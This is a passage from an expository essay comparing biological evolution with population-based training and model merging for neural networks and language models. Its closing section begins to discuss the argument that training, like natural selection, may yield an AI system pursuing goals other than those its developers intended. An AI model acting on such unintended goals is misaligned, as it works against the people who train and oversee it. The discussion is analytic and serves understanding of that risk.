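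Suppose that mutant A reproduces 10% faster than the original type and makes up a tenth of a population of a million when a single cell of mutant B appears, which reproduces 20% faster than the original type. Ignoring chance, A keeps rising for another 75 generations and reaches almost 99% of the population. B overtakes it after about 132 generations, and by generation 185 A has fallen below 1%. A's mutation was useful throughout, but it dies out because a better one arose in a different cell. This can't happen when only one mutant spreads at a time, which is the regime where a population follows the gradient like a single model.

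Such reversals are common in real populations. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing* found that in three other laboratory evolution experiments, 63% of the mutations common enough to detect became rarer after peaking. By the end, 36% of all detected mutations had gone extinct.

In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced DNA from the frozen samples of Lenski's twelve populations. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, a later reanalysis, describes prominent clonal interference in nine of them. In some populations, competition didn't produce a single winner, and separate clades (groups that each descend from one ancestral cell) coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations reached fixation within each. *Evolution in an unchanging environment* (Markov, 2017) summarizes Good's study as showing that at least nine of the twelve populations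 had split into clades that interacted without displacing each other.

Clonal interference alone can't easily explain such long coexistence, because the clade that picked up better mutations should have displaced the other long before. The reanalysis attributes the coexistence to ecological interactions, and other researchers have demonstrated negative frequency-dependent selection in one population. When researchers isolated one of the two types from communities of this kind, it consistently evolved into two types again.

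### What a rival can repair

A single training run has no competitor that could replace it. Reinforcement learning sometimes makes a model worse, for instance when its update steps are too large, and Xu and colleagues note that a collapsed model may not recover however long it trains. One possible reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every answer is wrong.

Developers save checkpoints, much as Lenski's group freezes bacteria, and can return to one from before the collapse. But somebody has to notice the failure, pick a checkpoint, and change whatever caused it.

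Population-based training (PBT) automates that repair. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it at DeepMind. It starts several models with different training settings and repeats four steps:

1. **Train.** Each model takes ordinary gradient steps using its own settings, such as its learning rate.
2. **Evaluate.** The program scores each model on the measure the developers care about, which needn't be the one that drives the gradient steps.
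3. **Copy.** A model that has fallen behind replaces its weights and settings with those of a better one.
4. **Alter.** The program randomly changes the copied settings, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

In one version of population-based training, every model in the bottom 20% copies a randomly chosen model from the top 20%. With 40 models, each of the eight weakest becomes a copy of one of the eight strongest. This process satisfies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

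In population-based training, the copies inherit everything their parents have learned. Animals mostly don't inherit what their parents learned, so this is closer to the inheritance of acquired characteristics that Lamarck proposed before Darwin. Gradient descent makes most of the improvements, and selection determines which partly trained models continue.

A toy problem in the 2017 paper illustrates why copying partly trained models helps. Each "model" consists of two numbers, and its score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares, so the best score is 1.2, when both are zero. Two models start at (0.9, 0.9), which scores −0.42. One model's training shrinks only the first number, and the other's shrinks only the second. Trained separately, each ends with one number at zero and the other at 0.9, for a score of 0.39. In the PBT version, the weaker model copies the stronger one's numbers every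 four steps and slightly changes its direction of training. A model that shrinks the second number can then start from a point where the first is already small, and the pair reaches the optimum. Most of the gain came from copying the numbers, and changing the directions added little.

In larger experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with the same number of independent models using randomly chosen settings. On 15 tasks in a simulated 3D world, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance with PBT and 93% without it. On four Atari games, it averaged 181% with PBT and 147% without. PBT helped less on a set of StarCraft II exercises (39% against 36%). In English-to-German translation, it raised the standard quality score from 22.30 to 22.65, over a baseline whose settings were already heavily tuned.

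The researchers also tried copying only settings or only weights on four of the 3D tasks. Copying and altering the settings alone beat independent training on one task, copying the weights alone beat it on two, and doing both beat it on all four. Population size mattered too. With ten models, PBT did worse than independent training on two of the four Atari games, but with 20 or more it did better on all four. The paper's explanation is that PBT greedily favours whichever model is currently ahead, so a small population can lose its variety early and get stuck.

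### Capture the Flag

In all these experiments, a model's score did not depend on the rest of the population. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018; published in *Science* in 2019) instead scored agents on their wins against one another. Thirty agents played Capture the Flag, a video game in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. The program put agents of similar skill into teams of two and updated their Elo ratings from the results. It regularly compared each agent's rating with that of another agent drawn at random, and if the difference was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one.

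Agents rewarded only for the result of a five-minute match learned nothing, because winning was too rare a signal to learn from directly. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, and learned by reinforcement to earn them. When one agent copied another, it also inherited the other's rewards, each of which had a 5% chance of changing by 20%. Selection thus favoured internal rewards that led to wins. Early in training, the agents gave a lot of weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later they reduced that weight and doubled both the reward for tagging an opponent (which sends the opponent back to base) and the penalty for letting the other team score.

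The finished agents were stronger than experienced human players. On maps that neither side had seen before, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games.

Scoring by wins makes fitness depend on the rest of the population. Suppose 18 of the 30 agents play a style that resembles rock, six play paper and six play scissors. If they meet at random, the paper-players mostly face opponents they can beat, so their ratings rise and other agents copy them. If 12 rock-players switched to paper, the scissors-players' ratings would rise instead. Because a rating is a single number, it can't show which agents beat which. With ten agents of each style, all 30 would have the same rating, although every rock-player loses to every paper-player.

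Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity and the greediness of the copying rule as limitations of the method. The following year, AlphaStar's league used exploiters and an archive of frozen players to keep opponents varied.

Later versions of PBT differ mainly in when a model is replaced. DexPBT, a 2023 method for training robot hands, always replaces the lowest-ranked models with copies of better ones, while models in the middle keep their weights and only change their settings. Other researchers replaced the random changes to settings with Bayesian search, which uses past results to estimate which settings are worth trying next. PopuLoRA, the self-play method with teachers and students, ranks each model only against others in the same role.

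### Eight language models in competition

Xu and colleagues, at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, adapted PBT to reinforcement fine-tuning for language models. They trained eight learners at a time, each a separate adapter on a frozen Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Each learner had four GPUs and trained for 66 hours. For one benchmark, they used a Qwen model with 9 billion weights and trained each learner for 90 hours.

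The learners run at their own pace, with no central program directing them. Altered settings can make one learner's training steps much slower than another's, so comparing the latest versions would favour whichever had used more computation. After each test on the validation tasks, a learner instead compares its score with those its rivals had after the same running time. What it does next depends on its rank and on the size of the gap. Suppose the eight scores are 80%, 79%, 79%, 78%, 78%, 78%, 77% and 70%:

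- The top six learners continue unchanged. Only the bottom two can be affected.
- The learner at 77% is 3 points behind the leader. That is more than 2% of the best score (1.6 points) but less than 5% of it (4 points), so it keeps its weights and alters its settings.
- The learner at 70% is 10 points behind, well over the 4-point limit, so it copies another learner's weights and then alters its settings.

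Both limits rise if the scores are very spread out. The wide margin makes sense because validation scores are noisy. One benchmark had 229 validation puzzles with two attempts at each, so luck alone could move a score by a point or two. Xu and colleagues also wanted to avoid frequent copying because it reduces diversity.

A learner that needs new weights picks a donor at random from the top three learners and up to ten saved checkpoints that match or beat the current best score. These checkpoints can come from any learner at any earlier time, so a lineage that has died out can return. For each setting, the learner is equally likely to copy the donor's value or keep its own. In the main experiments, each setting then has a 20% chance of changing, usually by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. The settings include the learning rate, the number of answers per problem, and which of two reinforcement learning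 methods to use.

The researchers compared this with eight learners that trained separately with the same computing budget. They used four benchmarks: Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles; Nemotron, a mix of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks; Gaia2, which simulates a personal assistant's work with email and calendars; and AppWorld, where the model writes code to operate everyday apps. The population's average test score was higher on all four. The "selected" learner in the table is the one with the highest validation score, which a developer would normally keep. All figures are percentages, averaged over the last fifth of training.

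| Test | Separate, average | Population, average | Separate, selected | Population, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

Someone who needs only one good model would gain less from the method than the averages suggest. The selected learners from the population and the separate runs did about equally well on Enigmata, and the one from the separate runs was 4 points ahead on AppWorld's challenge tasks. The population still did clearly better on the other two tests. The separate learners also benefited from starting settings that the researchers had tuned by hand over a series of trial runs, which the computing budget doesn't include.

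Xu and colleagues also ran a version in which eight learners started with the population's varied settings but never copied each other or changed settings. On Nemotron, the selected learner from this version scored 60.0%, while the full population scored 62.0%, and 60.1% when rerun with a different random seed. Trying several settings and keeping the best therefore accounts for most of the gain on Nemotron, at least for somebody choosing a single model. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the selected learner scored 72.8% and the full population 86.9%, so the interaction between learners seems to have mattered more there.

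### Recovering from bad settings

The population's advantage was clearest in another Enigmata experiment, which started training with plausible but poor settings, including a learning rate twice the tuned value. The separate learners improved at first, then got much worse and never recovered. The researchers also tested a population that copied weights but never changed its settings.

| Starting settings and method | Average | Highest validation score | Lowest validation score |
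|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, separate learners | 40.9 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Poor, copying only | 70.1 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Poor, copying and altered settings | 76.4 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| Tuned, separate learners | 75.4 | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| Tuned, copying only | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.5 |
| Tuned, copying and altered settings | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.0 |

All the columns give test scores, and the last two are for the learners with the highest and lowest validation scores. With poor settings, copying alone produced 29 of the 35.5 points by which the full method beat separate training. The learners in the copying-only runs all used the same bad settings throughout, so only chance made some collapse later than others. A learner that fell far enough behind could restart from a learner or checkpoint that was still performing well.

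The comparison doesn't show whether the replacement has to come from another learner. The separate learners had been better earlier in training, and a developer watching the validation score could have kept those earlier versions. A single learner could also return automatically to its own best checkpoint whenever its score dropped. The paper doesn't test this simpler remedy, which might recover much of what copying contributed. It would probably recover less of the last 6 points, which depended on finding better settings. By the end, the population's typical learning rate had fallen to about a quarter of its starting value, and the typical number of answers per problem had risen from 4 to 10.

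Two other experiments suggest that sharing trained weights improves results beyond what better settings achieve alone. On Nemotron, learners that altered their settings but never copied one another averaged 52.2%, compared with 60.6% for the full population. The researchers also combined the population's final settings into one configuration and used it to train eight new, separate learners. These did better than learners with the original settings but worse than the population, possibly because no fixed configuration suits the whole of training. In the tuned Enigmata run, the learning rate rose early on and then fell, and the number of answers per problem tended to increase later.

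The highest Enigmata test score by any learner was 81.0% in a population of 16, compared with 79.4% in a population of eight, but the larger population used twice the computation.

### How copying erases lineages

Copying also made the learners much more alike. The gap between the highest and lowest validation scores shrank from about 5 points to 1 with tuned settings, and from 19 points to 1 with poor settings. Some of this is the benefit of improving weak learners, but repeated copying also removes separate lines of descent, and would do so even if every learner were equally good.

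Take eight equally good learners. In each round, all eight places go to copies of learners chosen at random from the previous round, so a learner may leave several copies or none. To find how long it takes for all eight to descend from one original learner, trace their ancestry backwards:

- Any two lines of descent have a 1 in 8 chance of coming from the same parent in the previous round.
- If k separate lines remain, they form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the wait for the next two to meet is about 8 divided by that number of pairs, or 16/(k(k − 1)) rounds.
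- Adding up the waits from eight lines down to two gives 16 × (1 − 1/8) = 14 rounds.

The exact average is about 13.6 rounds, because several lines sometimes meet in the same round. More than half of that time passes while only two lines remain. Here genetic drift removes whole lineages instead of moving the centre of a single one.

PBT usually replaces one model at a time. If each copying event replaced a randomly chosen learner with a copy of another, eight learners would share an ancestor after 49 events on average. The tuned Enigmata run with eight learners had 82 copying events. Its copying also favoured the leaders, which speeds up the loss of lineages, although reusing old checkpoints can slow that loss or restore a lost lineage. With 16 learners, random copying would need 225 events on average, and that run had 180. All these learners began from the same base model, and copying removes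 the separate training that a replaced learner has had since then.

Jaderberg and colleagues charted the ancestry of models in two experiments in the 2017 PBT paper. In both, every final model descended from the same initial one, although several large families had survived for a long time. They point out that each copy has only one parent, so the number of surviving original lineages can fall but never rise. Altering the settings doesn't restore a lost lineage, but it does keep some variety in how the learners train. In Xu and colleagues' population with poor starting settings, for example, six learners ended with one reinforcement learning method and two with the other.

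In a population of bacteria, chance alone takes far longer to do this. By the same formula, the time in generations is roughly twice the number of individuals, and the daily transfer in Lenski's experiment carries over millions of cells. Selection can remove a lineage much faster, as when mutant B displaced mutant A. The coexisting clades persisted only because their success depended on one another.

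### The effect of a fixed validation score

PBT restores competition between lineages. It can replace a lineage that goes wrong with a better one without human intervention, and the experiment with poor settings shows how much this can help. Because PBT copies models by score, it also spreads any behavior that raises the score, whether or not the developers wanted it.

Clonal interference also occurs in population-based training. One learner might become good at Sudoku and another at Minesweeper. If the Sudoku learner's overall score falls too far behind, it copies all the other's weights and loses its progress at Sudoku, just as mutant A's useful mutation was lost. Xu and colleagues' method mixes the two learners' settings but not their weights.

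A fixed validation score doesn't restore frequency-dependent selection. Whether a learner keeps its place depends on how well the others do, but its score doesn't depend on how many of them share its approach. A learner that solves 80% of the validation problems does so whether it is the only one with its approach or all eight share it, so being rare can't make a losing approach win. GRPO has the same limitation when it compares each reward with the group average. In Capture the Flag, selection could depend on frequency because the agents' opponents came from the population itself.

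PBT gives rare types no advantage, so nothing maintains diversity indefinitely. Larger populations, wider margins and less frequent copying all delay the loss of diversity, but a learner with a low total score can still be replaced even if it solves problems no other learner can. In that respect, a PBT population resembles the bacteria in the shaken vessels, which all competed in a single niche.

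Speciation is even less likely, because any learner can overwrite any other. Two groups of learners might diverge for a while, but once one group falls far enough behind, copies of the other group's members start to replace its own.

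## Speciation, recombination and model merging

A learner in population-based training loses its progress when it copies another. Sexual reproduction reduces this kind of loss through recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents so that useful mutations from different lineages can end up in the same descendant. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is model merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one.

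Recombination works only if the parents' genes function together. Speciation ends the useful exchange of genes between groups, and neural networks can similarly diverge until merging them is no longer useful.

### How separated genes come to clash

Suppose a river divides a population in which every animal carries version a of one gene and version b of another. On one bank, a new version A replaces a. On the other, a new version B replaces b. A works well with b, and B with a, because each spread among animals that carried the other gene's old version. But no animal has ever carried both A and B, so selection could not have removed a bad combination. If the two groups interbreed again and A and B are incompatible, their hybrids may be sterile or die young.

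The Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller model, which William Bateson first described in 1909, explains how two healthy populations can produce unhealthy hybrids without either one passing through an unhealthy stage. The risk grows quickly the longer the populations are apart. Ten new gene versions in each population make 100 untested pairs, and twenty in each make 400.

If animals regularly cross the river, A and B end up in the same animals while both are still rare, and selection can remove whichever works badly with the other genes. The comparison between a population and a single model therefore had to assume that no group stops exchanging genes with the rest.

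### The loss barrier

The simplest way to merge two networks of the same design is to average each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried 30 proportions, from all of one network to all of the other. They measured the barrier between the two networks as the highest error of any mixture minus the average error of the two parents. If the parents misclassify 8% and 10% of images and the worst mixture misclassifies 50%, the barrier is 41 percentage points. The same formula applied to the loss gives the loss barrier. A barrier near zero means that no mixture does much worse than the parents' average, which corresponds to a healthy hybrid in biology.

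Two networks can have a high barrier between them even if they compute the same function. Here are two tiny networks that both compute y = x. Each has two hidden units, which multiply the input by a weight and pass on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network multiplies the two results by its output weights and adds them.

| | Hidden weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −2 |
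|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 | −2 |
| Network 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

For an input of 3, the hidden units in network 1 receive 3 and −3 and pass on 3 and 0, so the output is 1 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 3. Network 2 has the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks cancels every weight, so the merged network outputs zero for every input. Uneven mixtures also fail. With three-quarters of network 1 and a quarter of network 2, every weight is halved and the output is x/4 instead of x.

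Swapping the units in network 2 would make it identical to network 1, and averaging the two would then do no harm. But a layer with ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and a large language model has thousands of units per layer. Two networks that start from different random weights are very unlikely to end up with their units in the same order.

The analogy with hybrids is imperfect. Genes A and B clash because of what they do, but the two networks clash only because they store the same function in different places. Someone who knew the right order could rearrange one network to match the other without retraining either.

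### Why close relatives usually merge

Frankle and colleagues tested how much history two networks must share for their weights to be averaged successfully. They made two copies of an image classifier with the same random starting weights and trained them on the same images in different random orders. For all but the smallest network they tried, averaging the two copies' weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so starting with the units in the same order was evidently not enough.

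They then trained one network before making the copies. In two networks that classified small images, the barrier almost disappeared if the split came after 1.5% or 3% of training. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on a much bigger set of photographs, needed about 20%. Copies that split later also have less time to diverge, so the researchers repeated the test on the smaller networks with full-length training after every split. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the shared early training lowered the barrier.

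Two language models fine-tuned from the same base share all of the base's main training, whereas independently trained models share none. Most fine-tuning then changes the weights relatively little.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes a conjecture that independently trained networks have no barrier between them once their units are put in matching order. Large language models need more than reordering. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured a barrier of 4.60 between two separately trained versions of Pythia, a billion-weight model. At that height, the worst mixture typically gives the correct next word about a hundredth of the probability its parents do. Matching the two models by the similarity of their weights didn't help. Li and Shen then trained realignments,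 including rotations of each model's internal coordinates, that left the model's behaviour unchanged. This lowered the barrier to 0.23, and the worst mixture then gave the correct word about four-fifths of the parents' probability.

Much of the incompatibility between separately trained models comes from how their weights are arranged. The method worked less well on the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, where the barrier stayed much higher. A low barrier also shows only that averaging doesn't break the models, not that the merged model combines their skills.

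### When relatives drift too far apart

Merges can fail even between models that share a base. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 merges, each between models from the same base. Fifteen scored about as well as the base or better. The other seven did far worse, and none fell in between. One of the seven combined Qwen models for mathematics and coding, which score 84.4% and 81.8% on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths. The merged model scored 22.0% on GSM8K and averaged 49.5% across six tests, where the base model averaged 68.0%.

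The researchers used the specialists' weights to predict which merges would fail. For each weight, they measured how much the specialists' changes from the base varied. If one specialist raised a weight by 3 and another lowered it by 1, the average change is +1 and the variance is 4. A score based on this variance flagged five of the seven failures and none of the successes. The share of weights that specialists had pushed in opposite directions was misleading, because it was higher in some harmless merges than in the failed ones.

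The score didn't predict the failure of a merge between a coding model and its own instruction-tuned version. The two had changed in very similar ways, so disagreement between them can't easily explain the failure. The merging recipe moved the base only halfway towards their average, and the coding model may already have been so far from its base that the halfway point didn't work.

Lee and colleagues came closest to observing a barrier form when they trained two new specialists from copies of a small Qwen model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, their score for the pair rose roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, as expected if the models were moving apart at random. Merging the two still did no harm after each had trained on a billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers then raised the learning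 rate fivefold and continued for up to another billion tokens. Both specialists improved in their own fields, but their merged model fell 20.3 points below the base. Two populations adapting on opposite banks of a river can become incompatible in much the same way, without any selection for incompatibility.

Lee and colleagues also propose a repair that shrinks the averaged change before adding it to the base. This brought the maths-and-coding merge back to 67.8%, but it left the change at only about 2% of its original size, so the repair mostly returns the model to its ancestor. Shrinking every weight's change by the same factor, to match that overall size, gave 68.1%, although their repair did better on coding tests.

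Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, are more pessimistic about merging. They merged 25 groups of eight adapters, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original adapters' performance. The results depended heavily on the choice of tasks and little on the merging method. Much of the contrast with Lee and colleagues comes from the standard of success, since a merged model can match its base and still be much worse than each specialist at that specialist's own task. Merging eight models is also harder than merging two.

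Cao and colleagues found that the distance between models' internal activity on the same inputs predicted merging failure, while conflict between their weights didn't. If two models' internal states are a distance of 10 apart, no merged state can be less than 5 from both. The finding about weights doesn't necessarily contradict the variance score, because Cao and colleagues measured conflict in relative terms, such as the proportion of changes with opposite signs. Lee and colleagues also found relative measures unhelpful, but found that the absolute size of the changes predicted failure.

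Averaging models can also weaken the changes made by reinforcement fine-tuning. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this training changes relatively few weights, and different agents change different ones. If one of three agents has raised a weight by 3 and the others have left it alone, averaging raises it by only 1.

### M2N2 and competition for a limited score

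In most merging, someone chooses the models by hand and merges them once. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2, a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merges models repeatedly within a population. The program keeps an archive of models, combines two at a time, and adds the child if it performs better than the archive's worst member.

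For each merge, M2N2 picks a random point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio. With a ratio of 0.8, the weights before the split come 80% from one parent and 20% from the other, and the weights after it have the reverse proportions. Earlier methods usually fixed the boundaries in advance, for instance at the edges of layers. The variable split point resembles biological recombination, in which chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA at variable points. After several generations, a model's weights can consist of many blocks with different mixtures of ancestors.

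M2N2 also limits the total score available from each test example. If a model solves an example, its reward is 1 divided by the number of archive members that solve it. (For partial scores, the program divides the reward in proportion.) Suppose an archive of 20 contains maths models that solve the same 60 maths problems and shopping models that solve the same 40 online shopping tasks:

| Maths models | Shopping models | Each maths model earns | Each shopping model earns |
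|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 3.75 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 14 | 10 | 2.9 |

With ordinary scoring, a maths model would score 60 and a shopping model 40 whatever the mix of models, and selection would eliminate the shopping models. Here the rarer type does better, so the archive moves towards 12 maths models and 8 shopping models whether it starts with too many or too few of either. This is negative frequency-dependent selection, as in the hawk-dove game. Unlike the repulsion between the five adapters, it needs no definition of what makes two models different, because a model raises its score by solving problems that others can't, and not by changing its layout.

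The balance lasts only while no model can do both jobs. If a generalist that solves all 100 examples replaces one of the 12 maths models, it earns 60/12 + 40/9, or about 9.4, while the specialists earn 5 or less. Once generalists fill the archive, a returning maths specialist earns 3, while each generalist earns about 5.1. The rule therefore protects the specialists only until merging combines their skills in one model.

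M2N2 picks the first parent by its shared score and the second by its attraction, a measure of how well it complements the first. Attraction adds up the examples on which the second parent does better, giving more weight to those that few models solve. In an archive with 16 maths models and 4 shopping models, a maths parent's attraction to a shopping model is 40/4 = 10, while its attraction to another maths model that solves the same problems is zero.

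### What the M2N2 experiments found

Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small networks that recognize handwritten digits, starting from random weights. M2N2 was the most accurate of the merging methods by a wide margin. A standard genetic algorithm, with no shared scores, improved faster at first with merging than with mutation alone, but then got stuck at a worse result because merging had used up the population's diversity. Weakening the competition in M2N2 also sped up early progress and worsened the final result.

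They then combined two language models with 7 billion weights each, WizardMath for mathematics and AgentEvol for tasks such as online shopping. The archive held 15 models, and each method had 1,000 evaluations. The figures are test scores, averaged over three runs for the merged models.

| Model or method | GSM8K (maths) | WebShop (shopping) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
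| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Standard genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES, fixed layers | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

CMA-ES is an established search method, which here adjusted one mixing ratio for each layer.

The paper describes attraction and split points as crucial, but removing attraction lowered performance by less than half a point, which is less than the variation between runs. Split points added about 2.3 points. If the standard genetic algorithm also used split points, as it did with the digits, the limited score accounts for most of M2N2's 3.4-point lead over it. This is a modest result, since it comes from three runs on one pair of models.

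The merged model also lost nearly half of WizardMath's maths ability. Keeping both parents and sending each question to the right one would average about 81.6, or 18 points more than the best merged model. This takes twice the storage and can't help with a task that needs both skills at once, but merged models may struggle with such tasks too. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many methods' gains shrink substantially in tests that require new combinations of skills.

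Merging went better with four image generators from one family. M2N2's merged model matched the test photographs more closely than any parent did on two measures. It also understood English prompts well, although the researchers had used only Japanese prompts to choose between models.

### Breeding by fitness alone

GENOME, another method from 2025, breeds language models without any limit on the score. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, started with ten adapters for a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, each trained on a different kind of data. The method works as follows:

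1. Blend random pairs of the adapters to create a starting population of ten.
2. Choose parents with probability proportional to their scores on 200 examples of the target task.
3. Average the parents' weights, also in proportion to their scores. Parents that score 50% and 40% contribute about 56% and 44% of the child.
4. Add random noise to some of the weights in some models.
5. Keep the best models, and fill the remaining places at random, with better odds for higher scores.

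After ten rounds, the best model scored 49.3% on GSM8K, compared with 40.8% for the best original adapter. On DROP, a test of reasoning about written passages, it scored 35.3% against 30.4%. GENOME matched or beat the best adapter on all 12 tests in the main comparison, usually by a smaller margin than on these two. An extended version, GENOME+, also shifts models towards successful members of the population and combines the answers of the best three. It reached 51.2% on GSM8K and 47.1% on DROP.

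Zhang and colleagues removed one part of GENOME+ at a time and averaged the relative drop in performance over three tests. Choosing survivors at random lowered performance by 14.7%, and using one model's answers instead of combining three models' answers lowered it by 11.3%. Removing the merging of parents lowered it by only 3.7%. That figure understates the value of merging, because the starting population already consisted of blended models, and removing the initial blending lowered performance by 7.8%. Still, the benefit of combining three models' answers depends on keeping the models different, and merging tends to make them alike.

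If every child were the average of two randomly chosen parents, the variance of each weight would halve in every generation and fall to about a thousandth after ten. This loss of variation was also an objection to Darwin's theory in the nineteenth century, when many people thought that inheritance worked by blending. Genes mostly avoid the problem because a child inherits one version or another intact. GENOME slows the loss by merging only part of the population in each round and adding noise. M2N2's split points bring it closer to genetic inheritance when the mixing ratio is near 0 or 1, since the child then takes an almost unblended block from each parent.

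A model's score in GENOME doesn't depend on how many others share its skills, so models with rare skills have no advantage. Nobody has compared GENOME and M2N2 on the same models and tasks, so the best evidence for M2N2's limited score is still the M2N2 paper's comparison with a standard genetic algorithm.

### Merging in a released model

Some developers release merged models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech built T-pro 2.1 from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. T-Tech fine-tuned the model on examples from every field, then made three copies and used GRPO to train each as an expert for a different purpose: general requests, following precise instructions, and calling software tools. It then merged the instruction and tool experts and added the general expert to the result.

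| Model | Company's own requests | Instructions in Russian | Tools in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 66.0 | 78.7 | 58.2 |
| General expert | 70.7 | 77.3 | 55.6 |
| Instruction expert | 64.3 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
| Tool expert | 62.7 | 78.4 | 66.7 |
| Merged model | 69.6 | 79.9 | 66.0 |
| One model trained for all three | 70.3 | 77.0 | 60.9 |

The merged model kept about 91% of the tool expert's gain over the starting point and 75% of the general expert's, but only 30% of the instruction expert's. The single model trained on all three rewards did slightly better than the merged model on general requests and worse on the other two tests. Another single model, started from the general expert and trained with 1.7 times the budget, nearly matched the merged model.

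The order of merging affected the scores. In tests of all three orders, the one T-Tech chose averaged 69.0 on the company's own requests, while the others averaged 65.1 and 66.0. The difference may partly reflect how much each expert contributed. If every merge is half and half, for example, the last expert supplies half of the final model and the first two supply a quarter each.

The merged model handles 116 million requests a month inside the company. T-Tech also released an open-weight version, trained the same way but without internal data, that scores about as well on public tests. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes a similar process. The developers trained separate experts for science, coding and agentic tasks, fused them, and gave the fused model a final round of reinforcement learning.

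### What merging restores

Merging restores recombination, at least among close relatives. Each of T-pro's three lineages made progress that the others lacked, and the merged model inherited much of it. In population-based training, two of those lineages would have lost their progress when they copied the third. PopuLoRA, the self-play method with teachers and students, replaces some weak adapters with combinations of two better ones.

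Merging works against speciation because it recombines separate branches. T-pro went from one lineage to three and back to one. M2N2 keeps more branches alive for longer, but its limited score stops protecting specialists once a good generalist appears, and its attraction rule favours merging models with different strengths. In nature, when hybrids do badly, selection can favour animals that avoid mating with the other group, which widens the split. M2N2 discards bad hybrids, but its models cannot inherit a tendency to avoid the merges that produce them.

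Abrantes and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that repeated merging also selects for compatibility. A model that drifted too far from the rest would leave no viable offspring, so its lineage would stop improving and die out. They also suggest that adding a measure of compatibility to the attraction rule could let several "species" evolve side by side, with merging only within each species. That would be much closer to speciation than a loss barrier alone, because each species could keep adapting to its own tasks without interference from the others.

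Developers can keep lineages apart by not merging them, and unrelated families of open-weight models have barriers between them by default. These barriers are less complete than the reproductive barriers between species. *Replay, Don't Resample* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers now commonly train one expert per field and combine the experts through distillation, as in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. The student learns from the experts' word probabilities, so its weights don't have to line up with theirs. Two models whose averaged weights would be useless can therefore still pass skills to each other.

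## Does the argument from unintended goals depend on populations?

Every living person's ancestors all reproduced, yet many people use contraception and very few set out to spread their genes. The argument from unintended goals holds that training could produce a similar mismatch between what an AI system was trained for and what it pursues. If the human mismatch came from competition within a breeding population, a model trained as a single lineage would not have that cause of mismatch.

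### Squirrels, sugar and flattery

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which points out that before the twentieth century nobody even had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness. (This is a measure of how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives.) Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. It has four steps:

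1. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring.
2. It produced animals, including humans, that want other things. Those wants led to offspring in the conditions where they evolved, but may not do so elsewhere.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the relevant way, because both reinforce whatever gets good results, whatever the motive behind it.
4. A trained AI will therefore probably want things other than what its developers trained it for.

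*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a chapter of the supplement, illustrates the second step with squirrels. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread. A squirrel would need a much more sophisticated brain to hide nuts because it wanted descendants and understood what winter would bring. The human liking for sugar has a similar history. Our ancestors' sweet food was usually nutritious, so people who liked sweetness ate well without knowing anything about nutrition, and people still like it now that shops sell sweets.

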